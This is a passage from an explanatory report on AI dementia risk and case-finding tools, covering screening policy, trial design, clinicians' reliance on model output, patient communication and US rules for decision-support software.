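The US Preventive Services Task Force's current position, published in February 2020, is that the evidence is insufficient to weigh the benefits of screening for cognitive impairment against the harms (an "I" rating). It reached the same conclusion in 2014. The position covers people aged 65 or over who live in the community and have no recognised signs of impairment. The task force recommends neither for nor against screening, but it still wants doctors to stay alert to early symptoms.

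The UK National Screening Committee recommended against population screening for dementia on 27 November 2025. It had no accurate and reliable test to recommend, and it feared that screening would do more harm than good because so little treatment was available. The committee's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025) found 51 new studies of treatments, but only six involved people without symptoms, and none involved people whose mild cognitive impairment was detected through a screening programme. The next review is due in three years.

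At the same meeting, the committee also discussed prostate cancer screening. Using European trials, it estimated that testing 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 once would lead to 28 diagnoses and extend two lives, and it still proposed not to screen all men. Nobody can yet estimate how many people would benefit if 1,000 were screened for dementia.

The US position could change first, but progress has been slow. USPSTF finished its research plan in June 2025 and will now consider lecanemab and donanemab. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) recounts that the task force held no meetings to consider recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026, when it returned with eight new members. None of the three draft recommendations it took up covered cognitive screening, so the 2020 statement still applies.

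### The case for looking earlier, and the case against

One argument for earlier detection is that many patients get no support until a crisis, as a geriatrician wrote in response to the UK consultation. The geriatrician wanted cognitive tests for people over 65 who come into contact with health services, and for anyone who has had delirium, a sudden state of confusion that is more common in people with dementia. Another argument is that patients diagnosed too late can't have anti-amyloid drugs. People who favour earlier detection attribute the poor trial results to poor follow-up, which they think should be improved.

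Opponents can reply that this is a hope about future services. In IU CHOICE, most people who screened positive turned down the diagnostic assessment they were offered. In D-CARE, well-organised care for people who already had a diagnosis changed little beyond carers' confidence and satisfaction. Alzheimer's Society and Alzheimer's Research UK, which both campaign for earlier diagnosis, endorsed the UK decision not to screen, though they asked for the evidence to be checked every year instead of every three years.

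The evidence is against screening everyone and against scoring healthy people. The case for testing is stronger when the chance of dementia is high and someone has already noticed a problem, such as after delirium or when a patient reports memory trouble. It may also be stronger for adults with Down's syndrome. The Down's Syndrome Association told the committee that 9% of them have dementia in their forties and 32% in their fifties, and that doctors often attribute the early signs to the syndrome. But with rates that high, a clinic could offer everyone in the group regular assessments and would have little need for a tool to select patients.

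Neither committee has taken a position on using an algorithm to search health records for people to assess. The UK review covered only population screening, and the UK committee invites separate proposals for targeted programmes. The US review will assess the accuracy of brief cognitive tests that patients take themselves, not algorithms that search records. It will count better decisions, quality of life and safety as benefits, but not a rise in diagnoses, which was the main outcome in both D Cubed and eRADAR.

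## How should the next trials be designed?

Repeating D Cubed with more patients would not answer its main questions, because nobody checked whether the extra diagnoses were correct and no clinic used the questionnaire without the algorithm. The next trials need better outcome measures and a different way of assigning clinics, doctors and patients to groups. They should also come after cheaper studies have shown that the tool works on live data and that somebody acts on its results.

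### Four stages, and when to stop

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent-mode study | Whether the tool runs on live records, whom it flags and how often it is right | What doctors and patients do with a flag | Accuracy below the pass mark, or more flags than clinics can follow up |
| Small live study | Whether staff understand the output and act on it, and any common harms | Whether patients are better off, and any rare harms | Most flags lead to nothing, or staff treat a flag as a diagnosis |
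| Randomised trial | Whether the tool changes diagnosis, care or health | Whether the result holds elsewhere, or after an update | No gain in correct diagnoses or care, or harms that outweigh the gain |
| Phased roll-out | Whether the benefit lasts in ordinary clinics | Cause and effect, unless clinics start in random order | Accuracy, attendance or waiting times cross a limit set in advance |

A model with good retrospective results can fail completely on new patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from a children's hospital in Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On images held back from training, its AUC was 0.90. The researchers then ran it on new patients for five months without showing the output to the clinical team. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every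 kidney at the chosen cut-off.

The new patients were younger, but adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. Kwong and colleagues had used these patients to find the fault, so they retrained the model and tested it on a second group, where the AUC was about 0.91. A tool that searches health records could fail in a similar way if a laboratory renamed a blood test.

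A silent-mode study also measures the workload before any doctor has to deal with it. D Cubed's algorithm flagged 36% of the patients who had no questionnaire result, and a clinic that learned this in advance could raise the cut-off or decide not to use the tool. Measuring accuracy is harder, because researchers who examine patients and find dementia have to tell the patient and the doctor. It makes sense to do those examinations at the end, after counting the cases that ordinary care picks up.

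DECIDE-AI covers the small live study. D Cubed could have benefited from one. Boustani and colleagues found that uptake was poor when the system went live, so they retrained staff and changed the screens. Early patients may therefore have received a weaker version of the intervention. In the eRADAR trials, Dublin and colleagues planned to observe about 30 early visits in each health system, survey the first 40 or so patients and interview about 10 doctors, so they could fix problems as they appeared.

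A live study also measures attendance, which trial designers otherwise have to guess. Dublin and colleagues calculated the size of their trials assuming that 50% or 75% of invited patients would come, but only about 30% did. The trials may still have kept most of their statistical power. The researchers had assumed that 10% of high-risk patients would have dementia, which at 50% attendance means 50 cases per 1,000 invitations. The visits found possible dementia in about 50 patients per 1,000 invitations at Kaiser and somewhat more at UCSF.

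Small studies can easily miss rare harms. If none of 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients).

### Patients, doctors or clinics?

Randomising individual patients gives the most information per patient, but the same doctor then treats people in both groups. A doctor who gets alerts about some patients may start testing the memory of others too. This contamination gives the control group part of the intervention, so the tool looks less effective than it is. If contamination reduces the measured effect by a third, a trial needs 2.25 times as many patients to detect it, and will still underestimate the benefit.

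Randomising whole clinics avoids most of this, but at a high price. With D Cubed's average of 592 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is:

1 + (592 − 1) × 0.01 = 6.9

The trial's 5,325 patients then provide as much information as about 770 independent patients. At an ICC of 0.001, the design effect is 1.6 and the effective sample size is about 3,350. Because the ICC is so uncertain, the true effective sample size could be anywhere in this range or above it.

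By the same formula, at an ICC of 0.01, a clinic with *n* patients provides as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.01) independent patients, which can never exceed 100. D Cubed's largest clinic had 1,131 patients, equivalent to 92 independent patients, while a clinic with 461 was equivalent to 82. Enrolling more patients at a large clinic therefore adds very little information, and a trial gains much more by adding another clinic.

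Unequal clinic sizes reduce the effective sample size further, from about 770 to about 710 across the nine clinics in D Cubed, even if the analysis weights the clinics optimally. The smallest clinic had 27 patients and an effective sample size of 21. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives a simpler formula that uses only the average clinic size and how much sizes vary, and this puts the total at about 635. The three algorithm-only clinics had a combined effective sample size of about 190.

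Random assignment may also fail to produce similar groups when a trial has few clinics. With three clinics in an arm, one unusually keen doctor can shift the result. Rutterford and colleagues advise against trials with few clusters for this reason, and because many methods of analysis work less well in them.

A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 2,080 per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference D Cubed reported, a rise in diagnoses from 12.4% to 15.4%. A trial that randomised clinics the size of those in D Cubed would need about 14,400 patients per arm, or 25 clinics, at an ICC of 0.01. The researchers had expected a rise from 6% to 13%, which would have needed only three or four clinics per arm, so D Cubed was about the right size to detect that rise but far too small for the effect it seems to have found.

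If researchers have to examine patients, taking fewer from each clinic is cheaper. With 100 patients per clinic, the same trial would need 42 clinics per arm but only about 4,150 patients. *Case-finding of dementia in general practice and effects of subsequent collaborative care* planned for about 10 patients per practice, so its design effect was only 1.45 even with an ICC of 0.05.

Randomising doctors within clinics is often a good compromise. Dublin and colleagues expected about 36 high-risk patients per doctor at Kaiser, which gives a design effect of 1.35 at an ICC of 0.01 and 2.75 at 0.05. If contamination also reduced the measured effect by a third, the trial would need 3 to 6 times as many patients as one without clustering or contamination. That is still below D Cubed's 6.9, but only slightly at the higher ICC.

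Whether to randomise doctors or clinics also depends on the intervention. A computer can easily send alerts to some doctors and not others, so a trial of alerts should usually randomise doctors. A tablet in the waiting room or a nurse who works for everyone affects the whole clinic, so trials of these have to randomise clinics. Researchers can then make the groups more alike by matching clinics. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *TabCAT Brain Health Assessment in Primary Care* describes a trial of a tablet-based cognitive test in 26 clinics in southern California, which the researchers matched in pairs on features including how often each clinic already diagnosed cognitive impairment. D Cubed's analysis didn't adjust for clinics' existing diagnosis rates.

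Consent rules can also exclude the people a tool is meant to find. In the eRADAR trials, staff check that patients understand the study before booking a visit. A patient who can't show that understanding after three attempts needs a legal representative to consent, so someone with severe impairment and no close family can't take part. The researchers do alert that patient's doctor.

### Stepped-wedge trials

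In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts with usual care and switches to the tool at a randomly chosen time. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) argues that the design is easiest to justify when a health service already plans to introduce something in phases. If researchers are already sure that a tool works, they cannot ethically justify making some clinics wait just to measure its effect. The design can need fewer clinics than an ordinary cluster trial when clinics are large or differ a lot from one another.

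This design's main weakness is that the tool's results come, on average, from later months than the usual-care results. England's dementia diagnosis rate rose between June and October 2026, so a tool introduced in July could have appeared to work even if it had no effect. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing clinics that have the tool with clinics that don't in the same months.

Dementia case-finding adds two difficulties to trials in which clinics switch from usual care to the tool. A new tool will first identify a backlog of people whose dementia has gone undiagnosed for years, so its effect will probably be largest at the start and then shrink. Diagnosis is also slow, so patients may still be in follow-up when their clinic switches. If a clinic switches three months after a patient enters the study under usual care, that patient spends nine months of a 12-month follow-up under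 the tool.

Stepped wedge trials are also hard to run. *HELP! Problems in executing a pragmatic, randomized, stepped wedge trial* describes a trial of a programme to prevent delirium in older hospital patients that could not reach a valid conclusion because results varied widely between clusters, too few patients enrolled and the data were poor.

An ordinary parallel trial is therefore the better choice for testing whether a tool works, and a stepped wedge suits a roll-out that a health service has already decided on. Kaiser Permanente Washington is preparing an evaluation of its eRADAR roll-out, according to Lozano. If its clinics adopted the tool in random order, the evaluation would be much more informative at little extra cost. Few health services seem to publish this kind of evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor,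 adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### Separating the algorithm from the questionnaire

A two-by-two factorial trial has four groups, which get neither intervention, one, the other, or both. D Cubed had three of the four.

| | No questionnaire | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 12.4% | Not tested |
| Algorithm | 10.3% | 15.4% |

*Patients with a new diagnosis within 12 months in D Cubed.*

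The missing diagnosis rate would change how to interpret the other three. If clinics with the questionnaire alone had also diagnosed 15.4% of patients, the algorithm would have added nothing. If they had diagnosed 12.4%, the questionnaire would have had no effect by itself, and the two would work only together. That would fit the researchers' suggestion that the questionnaire made doctors trust the algorithm more.

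Factorial trials can need fewer patients than separate trials because every patient counts towards both comparisons. In a trial with 24 clinics, 12 use the algorithm and 12 don't, and the same is true of the questionnaire. *Dementia in residential care* reports a factorial trial of education that needed 200 people on this basis, 100 in each group being compared.

The saving depends on each intervention having the same effect with or without the other, and D Cubed's results hint that this may be false. Measuring how much the algorithm's effect depends on the questionnaire takes about four times as many patients as measuring an overall effect of the same size. *A Behavioral Economics–Electronic Health Record Module to Promote Appropriate Diabetes Management* describes a planned trial of six components in 66 practices, and says that testing each component separately would take a "prohibitively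 large trial".

A cheaper option for dementia is to randomise the algorithm's alerts by doctor and the questionnaire by patient. This would show whether the questionnaire answers help to find more cases. But it would be a poor test of whether they do so by making doctors trust the alerts, since a doctor who saw some patients' answers might trust the alerts about all of them. To test that explanation, researchers would have to randomise both interventions by doctor.

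### Choosing the outcome

Recorded diagnoses cost almost nothing to collect and cover everyone in a trial, but using them as the outcome counts wrong diagnoses as successes. Suppose a tool raises diagnoses from 120 to 150 per 1,000 patients, and 20 of the extra 30 are wrong. The trial would show a 25% increase in diagnoses, although only 10 more patients per 1,000 had a correct one.

The next trials should verify diagnoses in the same way in every arm, using assessors who don't know which arm a patient is in. Examining everyone with a new diagnosis would be enough to compare the number of correct diagnoses. In D Cubed, that would have meant inviting 702 people across the three arms, some of whom would have refused. To learn how many cases doctors still miss, researchers would also have to examine a random sample of undiagnosed patients from each arm. The memory tests in the eRADAR trials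 can't serve this purpose, because only patients in the intervention group are offered them.

Time to diagnosis seems a natural outcome for a tool meant to find dementia earlier, but an earlier diagnosis doesn't by itself make patients better off. If nothing else changes, a patient diagnosed a year sooner only lives with the diagnosis for a year longer. The result can also depend on how diagnosis is analysed. In D Cubed, patients in the combined clinics were diagnosed faster than those in usual care (hazard ratio 1.37, interval 1.12 to 1.68). For the algorithm alone, the hazard ratio was 1.14, while the odds ratio for diagnosis within the year was 0.84. Neither was statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, which is a good reason to choose one main analysis in advance.

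The care patients receive is closer to what matters. Dublin and colleagues will measure emergency visits, missed appointments and whether patients keep taking their medicines, all of which might improve if families get support. They list extra scans, blood tests and referrals separately, as a possible burden. D Cubed used similar tests as a measure of success, which is harder to defend because a patient without dementia gains little from a scan.

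Patients would probably care most about quality of life, but a trial can easily measure it in the wrong people. Averaging over everyone, as in the Indiana screening trials, can hide any benefit to the few who get a diagnosis. Comparing only the diagnosed patients in each arm is worse, because a tool that finds milder cases would make its arm look healthier even if it helped nobody. The fairest approach is to give both arms the same examination and compare the people found to have dementia, whether or not their own doctors had diagnosed it.

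The eRADAR trials measure harm by comparing deaths, hospital stays, suicide attempts or self-harm, and new diagnoses of depression between the two groups, and an independent board reviews the figures. Citing the IU CHOICE trial, Kleiman and colleagues expected no harm in D Cubed beyond a possible loss of confidentiality, but IU CHOICE was a poor test of the harms of a diagnosis. The next trials should also count wrong diagnoses and track how long other patients wait for the memory clinic.

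A sensible main outcome would be a correct diagnosis followed by defined care within 12 months, such as a medicines review and a family meeting. This outcome is common enough to measure in a trial of realistic size, and wrong diagnoses would not count towards it.

### Predictions ten years ahead

If 5% of people with a high score developed dementia within ten years, and prevention guided by the score cut this to 4%, a trial would need about 13,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If recruitment began in 2027, the result would arrive in the late 2030s. By then, the developers would have replaced the model, and doctors might have better treatments.

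Researchers can instead test each step between the score and the benefit. They first need to check the model's accuracy in a cohort recruited years ago. They then need a trial lasting a year or two that randomises people to receive either their score and advice based on it, or general advice without a score. The trial should measure blood pressure, smoking and exercise. If knowing the score makes no difference to these, there is no point in waiting ten years to see whether it prevents dementia.

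*Multidomain Dementia Risk Reduction in Primary Care is Feasible* used an intermediate outcome of this kind: a score, measured after about three months, made up of risk factors that people can change. All the patients, from ten Dutch practices, had a consultation about reducing their risk, and half the practices added a smartphone app. The study could therefore compare patients with and without the app, but couldn't show what the consultation achieved.

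A model can also convert changes in risk factors into expected health. *Personalized Disease Prevention (PDP)* planned to randomise 60 clinicians, each with 10 patients, and look for a three-month difference in quality-adjusted life expectancy. Such an estimate is reliable only if changing the risk factor changes the disease. Similarly, an improvement in a blood test wouldn't be enough to show that a prevention programme works. Lecanemab, for example, removes amyloid from the brain but slows decline only slightly.

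This evidence could justify using a score to offer safe, cheap advice, but not to offer a drug with serious side effects. Researchers should also ask permission to follow participants' health records, so they can compare dementia rates between the randomised groups after five and ten years at little cost.

### Studies under way

| Study | Design | Size | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabCAT | Cluster-randomised trial of a tablet test | 26 clinics, about 180,000 patients | 31 December 2026 |
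| PREDICTOM | Three-stage study of screening that starts at home | 1,180 people through the first stage by May 2026 | Not stated |
| BRAINIAC | Development and testing of AI in new NHS clinics | Ten clinics, more than 1,700 patients | First clinics in 2029, end of funding around 2032 |

The TabCAT trial is the closest to a result, though analysis will continue after the end date given in DecenTrialz's *TabCAT Brain Health Assessment in Primary Care*. Each clinic that adopts the test has six months to get used to it before the researchers spend 12 months measuring its effect, which avoids the start-up problem that D Cubed had. But doctors refer people they are already worried about, and no algorithm selects the patients, so the trial will add to the evidence from 5-Cog but won't show whether searching health records works.

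PREDICTOM, a European project, tests people at home, then in a setting like a family doctor's surgery, then with specialists. Botz, Brem and colleagues (2025), in *Dementia Care Research and Psychosocial Factors*, describe how it uses two models to select people for the next stage. One, trained on UK Biobank, predicts dementia within three to five years from common risk factors. The other compares a person's cognitive scores with those expected at that age. The researchers combine the two models' rankings and plan to examine the top 400 people and the bottom 215, with amyloid and cognitive impairment as the final outcomes.

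PREDICTOM's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia* reports that researchers had identified 189 higher-risk and 202 lower-risk people by May 2026. The cognitive model raised the number of people classed as at elevated risk by 28% in the group used to develop it. Nobody has yet compared the rankings with blood or spinal fluid markers, so it isn't known whether those extra people have the disease. If the researchers report accuracy only for the highest- and lowest-risk groups, the models will look more accurate than they are, because the 789 people in between are the hardest to classify. PREDICTOM can show whether the ranking identifies people with amyloid, but it doesn't compare care with and without the tool.

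The University of Exeter leads BRAINIAC, a £20 million, six-year research hub announced on 6 November 2026. It will use ten new NHS brain health clinics across the UK to develop AI that combines blood tests, brain scans, genetics, health records and digital memory tests. Dementia Researcher's *BRAINIAC* (2026) lists among the hub's aims making assessment and diagnosis 30–50% faster and flagging early risk in more than 40% of the people assessed, before they have symptoms. Neither aim measures benefit to patients, and a team can flag more people just by lowering the cut-off.

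Ten clinics are too few for a convincing comparison between clinics. If five used the AI and five didn't, with 170 patients in each clinic, an ICC of 0.01 would make the 1,700 patients equivalent to about 630 randomised individually. Randomising patients within each clinic would be better. Staff could run the AI for every patient and show the doctor the output for half. Each clinic could also hide all the output for its first few months, which would give BRAINIAC a silent-mode study before the comparison began.

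## What part must clinicians play?

The effect of a dementia risk tool depends on what doctors and nurses do with its output. D Cubed's messages made no measurable difference on their own, and even in the 5-Cog trial doctors acted on fewer than half of the positive results. Clinicians also have work to do before anyone runs a tool and after a patient gets a diagnosis.

### Before the tool runs

Someone who will do the follow-up has to decide what should happen to a flagged patient. In *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, a family doctor asked for any new tool to come with an intervention that is easy to access and creates little paperwork. For a tool that finds undiagnosed dementia, that means agreeing on who gives the memory test and which clinic takes the referral.

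Clinicians also know how many flagged patients they can assess, which limits the choice of cut-off. Suppose a practice has 1,500 patients aged 65 or over and the tool flags 540 of them, or 36%, about the share D Cubed's algorithm flagged. A nurse who can give five memory tests a week, 48 weeks a year, would need more than two years to test them all. If only 30% accepted the invitation, as in the eRADAR trials, the nurse could finish within a year, but a practice shouldn't rely on such low uptake. It could instead raise the cut-off until the tool flags about 240 people, the number the nurse can test in a year, but the tool would then miss more cases.

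Early advice from clinicians can also prevent problems with the data. *Facing Dementia in Primary Care* (Yates, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dementia alert for Australian general practice, based on a risk score called CogDrisk. Practice records lacked several of the score's variables, so the team used a reduced version, which was less specific and flagged 91,948 patients in one region. A doctor or nurse who used those records every day could probably have predicted the gaps.

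Researchers judge a tool against the diagnoses clinicians make. Clinicians have to examine patients for validation studies and also record diagnoses promptly in ordinary care. If a doctor writes "memory problems" in the notes to spare a patient the word dementia, a correct flag from the tool will look like a false alarm.

### Why doctors don't act on alerts

Only 34 of the 91,948 patients eligible for the Australian alert triggered it during a consultation between January and September 2024. The alert didn't work with some practices' software, and in the study's other region, western Sydney, no practice could use it. Doctors also doubted its accuracy. One told Yates and colleagues that pop-ups never appeared on the practice's system and that the tool was too clumsy and unreliable to use for case-finding.

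Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. Staff interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* cited alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after getting too many notifications. An alert can also seem useful but disrupt clinicians' work. *A Survey of Primary Care Clinician Experiences* asked US clinicians about an HIV-prevention alert and its linked questionnaire. Only 15 of the 33 who replied knew about the questionnaire. Most of those 15 thought the alert suited primary care, but only six thought it fitted their workflow. The exact proportions are unreliable because 88% of the clinicians invited didn't reply.

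Training is hard to deliver and doesn't solve these problems. The Australian programme's 90-minute online sessions on dementia drew 978 registrations, but only 277 people attended, including 172 GPs, about a third of the target. Those who came reported more confidence, but only three clinicians answered the survey two months later, too few to show whether attendees had changed how they worked.

Offering specialist help didn't attract doctors either. A geriatrician held 18 online drop-in sessions, and one GP came. Specialist support can still be useful, but a doctor with a worrying patient needs a same-day referral more than a later seminar. A health service can't assume that doctors will use support outside their normal working day.

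Workload and pay are recurring concerns. Diagnosing dementia can take several long appointments, and Australia's public insurance has no dedicated payment for them. For *Exploring the views of key stakeholders on dementia risk prediction* (2025), Morris, Schmidt-Renfree and colleagues interviewed 31 staff and 40 patients from 11 general practices in England about tools that predict future dementia. Staff liked the idea but wanted training, funding and longer consultations. One GP recalled that practices had been given money to score patients for frailty and suggested a similar arrangement for dementia risk. The review *Attitudes and Preferences Towards Screening for Dementia* describes studies in which most primary care doctors never explicitly discussed dementia risk with patients. It also describes one in which doctors feared that risk screening would overload services with people who had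 no symptoms.

A simpler intervention got a better reception in Australia. The researchers sent 457 practices a report comparing their recorded dementia diagnoses with the number expected for their patients, and some GPs were surprised by the gap. The study didn't measure whether diagnoses then rose. Its 24 interviewees were also mostly people who had taken part, and only one was a GP who had not. Still, a report like this costs little and doesn't interrupt a consultation, so it would make a good comparison for an alert in a future trial.

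### Diagnosing with and without a model

In a reader study, clinicians judge past cases with and without a model's help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebra*, asked six clinicians to predict who would receive a dementia diagnosis within three years. Each judged 20 cases from the raw data and 20 with a dashboard that showed the predicted risk and the evidence for it. Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *AD-CARE*, asked two neurologists and three radiologists to diagnose 100 cases, both alone and with an AI system's report.

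| Readers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebra, six clinicians | 65.8% | 83.3% |
| AD-CARE, junior neurologist | 69% | 79% |
| AD-CARE, senior neurologist | 77% | 83% |
| AD-CARE, junior radiologist | 69% | 80% |
| AD-CARE, intermediate radiologist | 71% | 81% |
| AD-CARE, senior radiologist | 76% | 85% |

These are large gains, but half of the Cerebra cases were high-risk, whereas only about 3–9% of patients in the health systems' own data went on to a diagnosis. With the dashboard, the clinicians' sensitivity rose from 58.0% to 87.8% and their specificity from 73.5% to 78.7%. At those rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 50 will be diagnosed, clinicians using the dashboard would find 44 future cases instead of 29 and raise about 200 false alarms instead of 250. Even with this improvement, more than four in five of the patients they judged to be at high risk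 would not receive a diagnosis within three years. The clinicians also felt more confident with the dashboard, which may do harm as well as good when most of the alarms are false.

The median time AD-CARE's readers spent per case also fell, from 59 seconds to 23, and the senior neurologist worked about five times as fast. It's hard to check a report against scans and test scores that quickly, so the readers may often have accepted the software's answer without checking it. The software alone was right in 84.9% of 10,303 cases, about as often as the best assisted reader. The 100 test cases may have been harder than average, but the study provides little evidence that doctor and software together did better than the software alone. If they didn't, the case for keeping a doctor involved has to rest on what the study left out, such as talking to the patient and the family.

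StateViewer, which Mayo Clinic developed to identify types of dementia from a scan of the brain's glucose use, is also promoted for faster reading. Its colour-coded maps are meant to show clinicians why it reached its answer. According to Patient Care Online (2025), readers using StateViewer worked nearly twice as fast and had 3.3 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. At those odds, a reader who was right 60% of the time without it would be right about 83% of the time with it.

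These comparisons can't show whether the explanations helped, although developers often present explanations as the way to earn doctors' trust. Clinicians using Cerebra saw the risk estimate and the evidence together, so the estimate alone might have helped just as much. A simple way to test this would be to add a third group that sees only the estimate.

### Trusting a model too much or too little

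A model can improve doctors' accuracy on average and still lead them to change some right answers to wrong ones. The clearest figures come from outside dementia, in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), where clinicians judged throat disease first alone and then with a model's help.

| Change after seeing the model's answer | Model right (536 readings) | Model wrong (264 readings) |
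|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 94 (17.5%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| From right to wrong | 15 (2.8%) | 28 (10.6%) |

Overall, the clinicians gained 56 correct readings out of 800, or 7 percentage points. The gain depends on the model's accuracy, which was 67% here. At 50%, the gain would have been about 3 points if the clinicians had reacted in the same way. A dementia tool that loses accuracy in a new clinic could therefore do harm by making more mistakes and by leading doctors to repeat more of them. Less experienced readers were more likely to switch to the model's answer when they disagreed with it (45%, against 35% for all readers).

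Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. Physicians who were wrong accepted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right rejected its incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. They were thus too sceptical in some cases and too trusting in others. This suggests that physicians need to know when the model tends to be wrong, because telling them to trust it more or less would mostly replace one error with the other.

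For primary care doctors, relying too much on a tool is probably most dangerous when it does not flag someone. Every tool misses some cases, so the lack of a flag is no reason to delay a memory test if a daughter reports that her father is getting lost on familiar streets.

It is harder to identify when a doctor has wrongly dismissed a flag. If only one in five flagged patients has dementia, a doctor who knows a patient well and decides against testing will usually be right. Researchers can tell good judgement from neglect only by examining some of the patients whose flags doctors dismissed.

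*Agentic AI for Scaling Diagnosis and Care in Neurodegenerative Disease* (2025) suggests requiring clinicians to give their own interpretation before they see the model's. They could rate their confidence in each possible diagnosis from 0 to 100, as neurologists did in *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*. Giving an interpretation first suits a memory clinic, where the doctor is already considering a diagnosis, but it's less useful when an alert concerns someone whose memory the doctor has never thought about.

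### Telling the patient

Most patients who came to the eRADAR "brain health" visits liked them. In *Patient acceptability of brain health screening in primary care*, Greenwood-Hickman, Hsu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 426 people after their visits. More than 90% felt comfortable discussing brain health and found the visit helpful, but about 11% felt upset. Some were worried about their results, some thought that poor hearing had made them do badly, and some found questions about their daily lives patronising.

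The survey results are probably too positive. The survey left out the roughly 70% of invited patients who never came, and only about 65% of visitors at Kaiser and 50% at UCSF replied. More than 70% of respondents had a college degree. The interviews by Hsu and colleagues, which deliberately included more people with poor results, also found little distress, but patients didn't feel they had learned anything new.

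Some patients also left without understanding what to do next. Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues recommend explaining the next steps clearly and, where appropriate, giving them directly to a relative or friend. Hsu and colleagues go further and suggest booking the follow-up appointment for the patient, or doing the memory test just before a visit to the doctor. Testing just before the visit seems more promising because it removes a step at which patients drop out. It resembles 5-Cog, in which doctors made most of the new diagnoses on the day of the visit.

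*Engaging Patients in User centered Design for Passive Detection of Dementia* (Fowler, Summanwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan in Indiana to use an algorithm to find people who may have undetected dementia or may develop it within one to three years. A nurse called a Brain Health Navigator would then see them, look for treatable causes, advise their doctor and answer the family's questions. The researchers are asking patients to help design the message that tells people about their risk. When the plan was published, 20 patients were due to attend a design session and the team had approached ten clinics, but there were no results yet. The message will be difficult to write, because "you may have dementia now" and "you may develop it in three years" need different wording and follow-up.

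Patients in the English interviews wanted to opt in before anyone calculated their future risk. They wanted time to think first, and didn't want the calculation to be just another part of a health check. They also wanted to know how accurate the score was and what they could do about their risk. Some worried that a high score in their medical records could affect their jobs or their travel or life insurance. Many would have preferred to hear the result from a GP but expected to see a nurse, and staff thought that anyone with the right training and enough sympathy could deliver it. All the patients were 60 or over, and 39 of the 40 were white, so Morris and colleagues can't show what younger people or other ethnic groups want.

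Not everyone wants to know their risk of dementia. Frentz and colleagues cite a survey in which 66.1% of people wanted to know their ten-year risk, rising to 82.3% if an effective preventive drug existed.

Opting in is harder to arrange for tools that search records, because their main advantage is reaching people who wouldn't ask for a test. D Cubed ran its algorithm without individual consent. As a reasonable compromise, a practice could tell all its older patients that it searches records for signs of undiagnosed dementia, and let them opt out. It could ask for explicit consent only for long-range predictions, which are less urgent. The invitation should state how many flagged people turn out not to have dementia, and the practice should be able to explain who will see the flag.

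### Reporting errors

Specialists are best placed to notice a model's mistakes and send corrections, according to *Agentic AI for Scaling Diagnosis and Care in Neurodegenerative Disease*. Cerebra stores corrections in a "notebook" and applies them to later cases. In a test, its AUC rose from 0.746 to 0.760 after six corrections, but a language model wrote them, so the test doesn't show how well doctors' feedback would work. Since each correction creates an unvalidated version of the system, it would be safer to collect corrections and test them together.

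Doctors will notice false alarms more easily than missed cases, since nothing prompts them to think about a patient the tool didn't flag. A clinic can correct for this by checking whether the tool had flagged each patient who is later diagnosed with dementia. Even then, the clinic will overestimate the tool's sensitivity if doctors diagnose more of the patients it flagged. Suppose 100 patients have undiagnosed dementia and the tool flags 60. If doctors diagnose half of those 60 but only a tenth of the other 40, the records will contain 34 cases, 30 of them flagged. The tool's sensitivity will appear to be 88% instead of 60%, and a model retrained on those records will learn to miss the same kinds of patients. To avoid this, clinicians have to keep testing a few patients whom the tool rates as low-risk.

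### Duke's new centre

On 12 October 2026, Duke University announced a centre to help move AI for ageing and dementia from research into practice. Duke University School of Medicine's *Duke launches national hub to advance trustworthy AI* reports that the centre will receive nearly $25 million over five years. It is one of five centres that the US National Institute on Aging supports. About $4 million a year will go to research projects around the country, at least 80% of it for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The centre will also make databases on ageing easier to combine and help researchers test tools in real clinics.

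Juliessa Pavon, a geriatrician and one of its three leaders, says, "We do not have a shortage of AI algorithms." She sees a shortage of tools that researchers have evaluated rigorously, that clinics have introduced safely and kept monitoring, and that have been shown to improve older people's lives. That fits the record of dementia risk tools, since more than 100 exist but very few randomised trials have tested them. But better evaluation would not have fixed the Australian alert's incompatible software or got doctors paid for long appointments. Software suppliers, insurers and governments have to solve those problems, and grant-funded researchers can do little more than document them.

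## Who decides that a tool is ready, and by what criteria?

No single body decides that a dementia risk tool is ready for routine use. A regulator decides whether a company may sell it, a health service or insurer decides whether to pay for it, and a hospital or practice decides whether to use it. They apply different criteria, and a tool can meet some of them before anyone has studied whether it helps patients.

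### Software that escapes review in the United States

Under US law, software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease counts as a medical device unless it meets four conditions, which Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. In short, exempt software has to:

1. avoid analysing medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
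2. work from ordinary medical information
3. support a health professional's decision without directing it
4. let that professional check the basis for each recommendation

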